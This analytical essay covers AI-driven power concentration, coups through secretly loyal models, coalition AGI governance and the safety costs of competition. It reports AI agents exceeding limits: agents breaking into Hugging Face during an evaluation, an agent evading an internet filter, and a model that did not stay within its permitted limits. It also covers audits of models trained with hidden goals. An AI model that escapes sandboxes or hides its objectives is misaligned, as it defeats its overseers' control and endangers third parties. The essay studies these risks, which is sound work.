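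The third danger is exclusive access. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so a few people have better AI than everyone else until the release. If research sped up greatly, those people could spend a few months planning, breaking into computer systems and designing weapons while the officials who might stop them had much weaker AI.

Different kinds of plotters would benefit from these dangers. A head of state could turn the existing army against the legislature, or use AI to gradually get around courts and elections. A company's leaders, who have no army, could secretly control the government's systems or build their own force.

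Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for 80,000 Hours, describes how a few people could end up in control even without a coup. As in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, automation would move wealth and political influence from workers to AI companies. AI could also flood public debate with persuasive content and make it hard to see who was gaining power, so opposition never formed. Courts and voters would have years to respond but no obvious moment to do so.

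Several poles would limit how far a single coup could reach. Suppose every pole has a 20% chance of falling to a small group. If one pole ruled the world, the chance of a world dictatorship would be 20%. With three independent poles of equal population, the chance of all three falling would be only 0.8%, but the chance of at least one falling would be 49%. The expected share of humanity living under a captured pole is 20% in both cases, so having several poles makes a world dictatorship much less likely but doesn't reduce the number of people expected to live under a dictatorship.

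Most people would probably still prefer three poles, because a free pole could take in refugees and serve as an example to the others. But that advantage could be temporary. Davidson thinks a group that seized power would be unusually able to stop its technology from spreading, so the captured pole might outgrow the free ones. Rivals can also help plotters when they expect a friendlier government, as Britain and the United States did in Iran in 1953.

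### Merging the projects inside a bloc

Some plans for governing AI would merge all Western AGI development into one project. In a rough research note for Forethought, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson expect such a merger to concentrate power in several ways.

Rival companies employ many of the people who could recognise a tampered model and have a commercial reason to expose a competitor's misconduct. After a merger, these people would work for the same company. If five independent groups each have a 20% chance of finding a secret loyalty, there is a 67% chance that at least one will find it. A single merged group would have a 20% chance, unless it used its larger staff to search much better.

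Outsiders would also get less access to advanced AI, because a single project would face no competitive pressure to sell its best systems. Hadshar and Davidson consider this a serious loss of power for everyone else, because future AI may let people do things that today's chatbots can't.

The project would also be closer to the government. Officials have limited time, and there is only one president, so they can be more involved in one project than in several. This closeness would give the project resources beyond AI and make the project and the government less independent of each other. With only one project to oversee, officials also couldn't compare what different companies tell them.

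Good design could offset some of this. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell access to them. The law could forbid the project to lobby politicians, buy advertisements or invest in the media. But a company facing competition has to sell its products to survive, whereas a single project would sell access only because of a policy that the politicians in charge of it could reverse. Hadshar and Davidson wrote that they had seen no plan that was nearly robust enough, and asked what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it was very powerful.

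A merger might make model theft harder, because there would be fewer security systems to attack and more money to defend them. But the merged project would be a more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have just as many buildings and employees to protect. Hadshar and Davidson can't tell which effect would be larger, or whether a merger would speed up or slow down the race with China.

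Their best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power. They hold this view loosely and are more confident that nobody should be sure a merger would be good. They also accept that centralisation would make less difference if power were going to concentrate anyway. This matters because the Fable order showed how much power the government already has over private companies. Having several companies may still protect the public from any one of them.

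### What the leading state holds over its members

A country that belongs to a bloc but doesn't lead it depends on decisions made in another capital. Since late 2025, the United States has built Pax Silica for such countries, and China has built the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Pax Silica is a supply-chain alliance whose founders signed a declaration in December 2025. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai.

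| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | United States | China |
| Size | 24 members reported in June 2026 | 29 founding signatories in July 2026, 38 by late November |
| Legal form | Non-binding political declaration | Organisation founded by treaty |
| Main purpose | To protect supply chains for AI and chips | To share AI, train people and agree on standards |
| Political conditions | Members are "aligned partners" | None tied to political systems |
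| Leader's main leverage | Licences for chips, cloud services and models | Open-weight models, training and technical standards |

The figure of 24 comes from the Financial Times, as cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. WAICO's later total comes from the Russian business site Klerk.

Washington has much more power over its partners than China has over its own, although WAICO is the more formal of the two. Analysts told Reuters that power in AI depends on access to chips, the ability to train models, access to finished models and influence over standards, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. The United States still leads in most of these and can withhold both chips and hosted models, whereas China has too few advanced chips to offer its partners many.

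The European Commission announced the EU's membership in Pax Silica in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), after France had described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, attributes part of Europe's weak position to the lack of a cohesive semiconductor policy. In *Pax Silica*, the institute also interprets the US National Security Strategy as treating a fragmented Europe as easier to manage.

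In November, the United States and nine partners also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, cooperate on enforcing their export policies, and set up working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security. They recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the declaration doesn't guarantee any member access to chips or models, and it contains no voting rules. Washington can therefore still withhold technology from the partners that have promised to help keep it from hostile countries.

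Washington also uses the alliance to influence how other countries regulate AI. In June, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to favour pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The November text uses the Trump administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence", with a footnote for participants that prefer the old name.

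China's influence through WAICO is likely to grow more slowly. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. A country that builds its public services to Chinese standards would have to pay to rebuild them before it could switch. Xi also pledged 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years. Even if all of them went to WAICO's 38 signatories, each would get only about 26 a year.

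Observers disagree about how much WAICO matters. A commentary in The Jakarta Post says that it "binds no one", while The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that it needs no formal authority to shape how the world uses AI. The second view is plausible for poorer countries that have no AI rules yet, but less plausible for rich ones, since no G7 or EU country was among the founders.

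Security guarantees add to the American advantage. Japan and South Korea rely on American troops and nuclear weapons, which makes an open dispute over chips risky for them. China's only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea. But allies under American protection don't always comply. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington withdrew the measure within five months. The Europeans depended on American protection, but they could make most of the equipment themselves.

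Members can also play the two leaders off against each other as long as they can join both blocs. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. In October, China invited the EU to join WAICO, according to a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, relayed by Zerkalo. Members would have less freedom to play both sides if Washington made chip access conditional on staying out of Chinese institutions. A small group that seized the American government would gain all of its leverage over allies. America's chip suppliers could retaliate, but their own AI services would also be at risk.

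### Whether rivalry drives consolidation

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly gave the best-known argument that foreign rivals make governments more powerful at home. "War made the state, and the state made war", he wrote in 1975. To survive, a European ruler needed soldiers, money to pay them, and tax collectors to raise it. He also had to disarm local lords who could refuse to pay. Rulers who failed lost territory to those who succeeded, and by Tilly's count the number of more or less independent political units in Europe fell from about 500 in 1500 to about 25 in 1900.

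Like Kulveit and colleagues, Tilly traces political rights partly to rulers' need for taxpayers and soldiers. But states under the pressure of war developed very different regimes. Merchants kept a great deal of power in the Dutch Republic, while Russia's rulers relied more on force and serfdom. An AI monopolist would face the same pressure from abroad but need people less, so he could build up the state without offering them much in return.

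In 1941 the political scientist Harold Lasswell warned of a "garrison state", in which constant danger from abroad would bring specialists in violence to power. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) argues that the United States largely avoided this outcome during the Cold War. Distrust of central government limited taxes and conscription, and the military bought most of its weapons from private companies. Military spending fell from about 14% of American output in 1953 to about 5% in the late 1970s. The rivalry even helped to expand civil rights. In 1952 the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation was damaging the country's reputation abroad.

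The record is worse for technologies that the American government considered decisive. In 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear reactors and the material for bombs, and private companies couldn't own reactors until 1954. Radio became a private monopoly after the US Navy encouraged General Electric to set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919 to keep a British company from dominating international radio. RCA then pooled its patents with those of the other large American companies. The Justice Department sued the group in 1930, and RCA's owners had to give up their shares two years later. Rivalry encouraged consolidation in both cases, but independent legislators and courts could later loosen it.

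Some of the American government's measures in 2026 concentrated control over AI, while others left it with the companies. In the Fable case, the government took direct control of who could use a private company's product. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, which Trump signed with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, is much gentler because it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies remain separate competitors, so the arrangement is far from a national project.

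Rivalry with China can also lead a government to leave companies alone, because slowing them down might put it behind. The accord could still lead to consolidation later. Its signatories will meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a line from the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Large companies could write rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow. But Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign, so the largest companies didn't act as a single group.

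So far, American policy in 2026 supports a weaker version of Tilly's argument. Rivalry has given the government reasons to intervene in AI companies but hasn't led it to merge them. China offers little evidence either way, because the Communist Party had firm control over Chinese companies before the AI race began. A better test would be whether Washington gave up some of its control if relations with Beijing improved.

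### Several companies and outside auditors

The simplest remedy is to keep several AI companies in every bloc. A government could also buy its military AI from more than one of them, so that one secretly disloyal supplier couldn't give anyone control of the whole army. Whether this helps depends on how much of the army a coup needs. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being secretly disloyal, splitting the army evenly between two suppliers instead of relying on one cuts the chance that disloyal suppliers control all of it from 5% to 0.25%, but raises the chance that they control at least half of it from 5% to nearly 10%.

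| Suppliers | Forces needed for a coup | Chance that disloyal systems control enough |
|---|---|---|
| One | All or part | 5% |
| Three, each with a third of the forces | A majority | 0.7% |
| Three, each with a third of the forces | Any third | 14% |

Having more suppliers is safer only if the loyal systems can stop the disloyal ones. If a third of the forces could seize the capital before the rest reacted, each extra supplier would add a way for the coup to succeed. Having several suppliers also protects less against a president than against a company, because all the systems may take orders from the same commander-in-chief. Competition law has a similar weakness, since the government that enforces it might itself want a merger.

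The White House accord relies on oversight of each company, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in four layers. The company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

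These layers are better suited to preventing accidents than coups. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". If the people in charge intended a model to serve them secretly, controls they had designed might work as intended and still miss it. To guard against coups, the auditor would have to check whom the model obeys, what it does when ordered to break the law, and who can use versions the public never sees.

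It would also need deep access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The accord's four commitments contain no rule about what an auditor may see.

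Another problem is that companies pay their own auditors. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. After Enron's fraud came to light, Congress created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. A similar board for AI would make auditors less dependent on the companies but more dependent on the government. To protect against both kinds of dependence, auditors could report to the legislature and to allied governments as well as to the executive.

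Even honest reports help only if someone can act on them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days with a mostly new board. Employees might make the same threat against a chief executive who attempted a coup, but it would have little force once AI did most of their work.

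### A coalition project with fixed votes

MacAskill proposes a coalition of democracies to prevent both a national dictatorship and a careless race. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains his detailed design, including a draft treaty. His model is Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. He compares the coalition partly with a project that the United States would run alone, which reduces the apparent conflict with Hadshar and Davidson's warning about a single Western project.

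The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would promise not to train very large models without the project's approval. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% together. Another 10% would go to all countries that follow the rules, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%.

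Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and all the other founders together hold 67%, just enough to pass one. Everyone other than the United States holds at most 48% combined, so the United States could veto any major decision.

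The proposal's summary also requires two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, so any four of the nine could block it. But the draft treaty leaves this rule out. Companies may buy part of the last 23% of the equity but get no votes. If they bought 22 of those 23 points and only voting equity counted, the American share would be 52 out of 78, exactly two-thirds, and the United States could take every decision alone. To prevent this, a final treaty would have to fix the vote shares separately from the equity or restore the rule about founders.

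Enforcing the project's agreements also counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto any attempt to enforce the treaty against itself. The list of major decisions does not include how the project's staff may use a model before it is deployed, although a small group with exclusive access could gain power through that use alone.

MacAskill proposes other safeguards besides votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have kill switches for its data centres. The members would also divide the encrypted model among themselves, possibly with Shamir's secret sharing. A simple version hides a secret number, say 7, as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. One member learns that the line passes through (1, 10) and another that it passes through (2, 13). Infinitely many lines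 pass through either point, so neither member can work out the secret alone. Together they can draw the line and find the 7. More complicated curves can require five or six members to cooperate.

Splitting the secret among the members protects a stored model better than one in use. To run the model, the members have to reassemble the secret, and whoever controls the data centre might then copy the model. Tamper-proof chips like those that Petrie and colleagues propose would make copying harder. A kill switch also has to resist being disconnected, since a government that had decided to break the treaty would probably try that first. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept such switches. As an alternative, he mentions Finnveden's suggestion that each founder own a fixed share of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

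The treaty would be temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because its leading country, the United States, gave up its majority. The American company Comsat began with 61% of the votes under an interim agreement, but the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, limited every member to 40%.

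However, Comsat needed its partners. A satellite call from New York to Paris required a ground station in France, so the other members could make the system much less valuable by leaving. An AGI project would need its partners much less once it could design and make its own equipment, so an expiry date five years after AGI would probably come when their bargaining power was lowest. Members would be safer if the treaty's permanent terms took effect before the project reached AGI, or if their control over the chips didn't depend on later American consent.

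The atomic bomb is the more worrying precedent. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of it, and many legislators didn't know about the agreement. Britain had no vote on the law and no court where it could object. It tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and its first hydrogen bombs in 1957, and the United States resumed close cooperation in 1958. By then Britain had something to offer and could manage without American help. Members of an AGI coalition would find it much harder to develop the technology themselves, because they would have promised not to train large models of their own.

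MacAskill has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software will have a fairly modest effect, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would weaken the case for a joint monopoly. If self-improvement instead makes progress very fast, the members would have the strongest reason to set up the project, but they would also have the least time to secure their control over it.

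## What several competing poles cost in safety

MacAskill wants a joint monopoly on AGI partly because a project with no close rival could stop and fix a dangerous system without losing its lead. Competing poles have less freedom to do this. A second or third pole may keep the first from ruling the world, but it may also make it more likely that one of them builds an AI nobody can control.

### How a race wears down caution

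*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the best-known model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

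A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to a maximum µ, and the higher µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score, which will often change the winner if µ is 1, but seldom if µ is 10.

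Suppose two teams, with e and µ both equal to 1, have chosen the same s, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. If one team lowers its s by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s, so this adds 0.01 × s to its expected payoff. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore benefits from the cut whenever s is above 0.5. Both teams keep cutting until s reaches 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

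Each team then has a 25% chance of building a successful AI. If both had taken every safety precaution, each would have had a 50% chance. Both would prefer that outcome, but either could gain by being slightly less careful than the other.

With n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, each chooses

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

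| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when taking risks would help them win. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to make up for it. If everyone's capability is public, the leader is only as cautious as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%.

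More teams usually mean more risk. The one exception is that extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With µ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

For teams that know nothing, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so two teams with an enmity of 1 are exactly as dangerous as four with an enmity of 0.5. Merging a country's AI companies into one national project would reduce the number of teams, but two governments may well hate losing to each other more than two companies do. A world with a few national monopolies could therefore be as dangerous as today's larger field of companies.

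The model makes strong assumptions. The teams choose once, at the same time, and can't respond to what the others do. They know exactly how much risk they are taking, and the race ends when one team wins the only prize. If several poles survive, each will run its own powerful AI, and the risks add up. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 14% with three developers and 34% with eight. Naam says he would change his mind in this situation, where a single model could threaten human survival.

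A lone team would choose complete safety in this model, since the only drawback of caution is falling behind rivals. Real monopolists can misjudge a danger or ignore it, and they have no rivals to point this out. Suppose a lone project takes every precaution it knows of but has a 20% chance of overlooking a fatal flaw. It would be more dangerous than a competitor that knowingly runs a 10% risk. Chatham House similarly says that a more diverse market reduces groupthink. But one developer's discovery of a flaw helps the others only if they hear about it in time to act.

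### When rivals have reason to slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that developers choose only once. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

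Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to exceed the limit. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern that neither firm gains by leaving. If the danger is high, restraint is the only equilibrium. In between, either is possible, and the outcome may depend on what the firms expect of each other. Faster safety research and more patient firms both favour restraint. Purely selfish rivals can therefore hold back without government enforcement, provided each believes that a disaster would ruin it too.

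Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but in their model each team makes a single choice, so it can use knowledge of its rival only to decide how much risk to take. In a continuing contest, a team can also notice that its rival has broken a truce, and the prospect of being noticed discourages cheating. AI development goes on for years, so openness is probably safer overall, though a sudden report that a rival is close behind could still frighten a leader into cutting corners. An internal monopoly could hide its progress more easily, because it would have no domestic competitors or free press to expose it.

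Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much more slowly developers would go under a common rule. He models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making its AI more capable. It gets the whole benefit of arriving early, including better odds of leading the market, but considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates for everyone.

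| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule binds every lab | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He took the 75% from a published scenario and set the strength of competition so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. When he starts from 25% instead, a common rule still cuts the risk, to about 4%, but the size of the effect changes a lot.

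If only one lab slows down, the risk falls much less than under a rule for all three. When one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Labs also cancel part of the benefit of extra safety work, because they respond to the lower danger by racing harder. If all three raise safety work from 5% to 25% of their compute, the risk falls to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed.

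In Gan's model, complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. Gan acknowledges that real publications are late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals, which his model does not include. Governments that regard AI as the basis of their power are unlikely to publish everything, so openness suits companies better than hostile blocs.

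Customers and courts can also give companies reasons to be careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the things that can stop competition from reducing safety. Chatham House advises companies that strong testing and auditing can become a competitive edge, because some customers will trust them more. Customer pressure works best against failures that the customer would suffer, such as a model deleting files. It works less well against catastrophes, because nobody can switch suppliers afterwards and a buyer who chooses the safer model is still exposed to everyone else's. Customer pressure also depends on having a choice of suppliers, which an internal monopolist's customers lack.

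When one company holds back a dangerous model, another may sell a similar one. Chatham House cites Anthropic's decision to delay its Mythos model as an example of restraint that less scrupulous suppliers could exploit. It also expects governments to regulate less as they come to see falling behind as a threat to their survival. The EU has already weakened and delayed parts of its AI Act out of concern for European companies.

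Chatham House warns that countries with separate technology might also attack more freely, because they would have less fear of the damage spreading back to them. In 2017 NotPetya, a cyberattack on Ukraine attributed to Russian proxies, spread around the world, did an estimated $10 billion of damage and hit Russian systems too.

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a racing game in pairs. A safe move took a player one step forward and an unsafe move one and a half, but each unsafe move raised the player's risk of a setback at the end. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect how they played, but the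 data supported neither prediction. A later, exploratory analysis found that players took more risks after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind. Players risked only their own setback, whereas an AI disaster would also hurt the more careful side, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to the fear of losing than of how rivals treat a shared danger.

### Agreement among more developers

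If a common rule is much better than restraint by one developer, the number of parties who have to accept it matters. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. The agreement he describes would ban training runs above a certain size, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let countries check one another's compliance.

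Today, he thinks, such an agreement could start with the United States and China, each of which would bring in its allies. This would be harder if AI development spread to more places, giving negotiators more parties to satisfy, or if more countries stopped following either power. For example, if each developer has an independent 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90% with two developers and 60% with ten.

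The number of possible developers also grows as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 1,200 in four years. Inspectors would then have to look for much smaller groups of chips in many more countries. A trained model is even harder to control, because a few chips can run it and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

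Barnett therefore wants governments to keep chipmaking concentrated and to discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. That would keep it possible to slow or halt AI development, but it would also keep middle powers dependent on the countries that own the data centres. Each pole added to protect against monopoly makes a common limit harder to agree on and enforce. Agreement would be easiest with two poles, but two was the least stable number above one in the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues.

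Naam would object that restricting access leaves defenders without the tools to protect themselves. He has a good case where a defence exists and people can install it quickly. A hospital with a capable model can look for flaws in its own software before criminals do, and a rented model is enough as long as its owner doesn't cut off access. But wide access also gives attackers the same models, and his case is weaker for an engineered disease, where one attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to produce and distribute.

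Rivals could offset some of the danger by inspecting one another's AI systems. The START treaties are an encouraging precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But AI systems are harder to count than missiles, and the inspection tools themselves need checking. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest wrote software for verifying nuclear disarmament that was meant to look legitimate but give false results. The winning program accepted an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling a fake.

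### A future that nobody chose

Competition can also take the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, without any single disaster. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, and his main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, a change that no one decided on or could have stopped.

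AI could start a similar process, for instance if rivalry pushed governments to hand it defence and economic planning, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Assadi imagines digital minds that can copy and modify themselves, with the hardest-working versions displacing the rest. After enough rounds of copying and modification, their goals might have little to do with what anyone originally wanted.

He names three conditions that could prevent this:

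1. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants.
2. Strong coordination among independent powers could achieve the same. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along by one each day, which prevented overfishing without outside enforcement.
3. A strong advantage for defence would let each community ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for as long as farmers couldn't reach them.

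If an evolutionary future is certain without a world government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least the chance that there is no world government, times the chance that there is then no strong coordination, times the chance that there is then no strong defensive advantage. Someone who puts these chances at 80%, 60% and 50% should put the chance of an evolutionary future at 24% or more. Assadi endorses no particular figures, but argues that to dismiss the possibility, a person needs to be very confident of at least one of the three conditions that could prevent it.

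A world with several poles has no world government by definition, so its people have to rely on the other two conditions. A defensive advantage suits the case for multipolarity best, because secure poles could safely differ and refuse changes they disliked. It is uncertain whether AI will favour defence, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally expect it to favour offence.

Assadi doesn't claim that an unchosen future would be bad. Competition has produced much that people value, and if the future is chosen, a dictator could be the one who chooses it. He also accepts that countries today keep many practices that seem to hold them back, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than dirtier fuels. But he suspects they can do this because of unusual wealth and because technology changes too quickly for competition to weed out less efficient ways of living. Rivalry between AI powers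 might do its damage more slowly than a reckless training run, and people would have no obvious moment to object.

### Restraint among rivals in 2026

The first real test of whether competing developers would slow down came in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

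On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the company then paused all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI later shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in tests.

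These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic view of racing, in which no developer dares to stop unless all the others do. But they came after something had gone wrong, and those that have ended lasted weeks, whereas Gan's common rule would add more than four years. Fear of a catastrophe also may not have been the main motive, since an attack on another company exposes a developer to lawsuits and official investigations.

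Competitors carried on, and Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. This doesn't settle whether the companies were racing, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a follower also keeps going at full speed while a cautious leader waits. The difference would appear only when the follower caught up and either stopped too or rushed ahead, and a pause of a few weeks is too short to show which it would do.

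The July attack is also some evidence on who catches a developer's errors. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The research groups METR and Redwood later published reports on it. These outsiders helped, but none was a rival frontier developer. A single world project could have outside reviewers too, but excluding them would be easier for it than for a company that has to answer to a government and to its customers.

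In September, Amodei publicly called for developers to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would need. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised to match it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. So one company's commitment can encourage another's, at least when neither has to give up its position.

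The racing models predict that companies will support a slower pace, since every team would prefer a limit that bound them all. But established companies might also say they support one because they want rules that keep newcomers out, as some critics warned. It's impossible to tell from public statements which motive a company has. Keeping a commitment that put it at a disadvantage, even as a rival overtook it, would be much better evidence of a company's motive. Companies that agree on a pace among themselves may violate competition law, so they probably need the government's help.

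The US government refused to limit the speed of AI development. Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*. The White House accord, signed days later, provides for audits but sets no speed limit, and Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. The dialogue with China could still lead to a joint limit.

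All the developers that paused were American companies under one government, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how rival blocs would treat each other. Washington's refusal to impose a common limit on its own companies, though it had the power to, is more relevant. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Trump's reasoning that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that America will stay ahead of China. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, in which case the United States may be giving up safety to beat an opponent that isn't racing. Merging the American labs would have ended the race between them, but a single national project under the same president would still have had orders to stay ahead of China.
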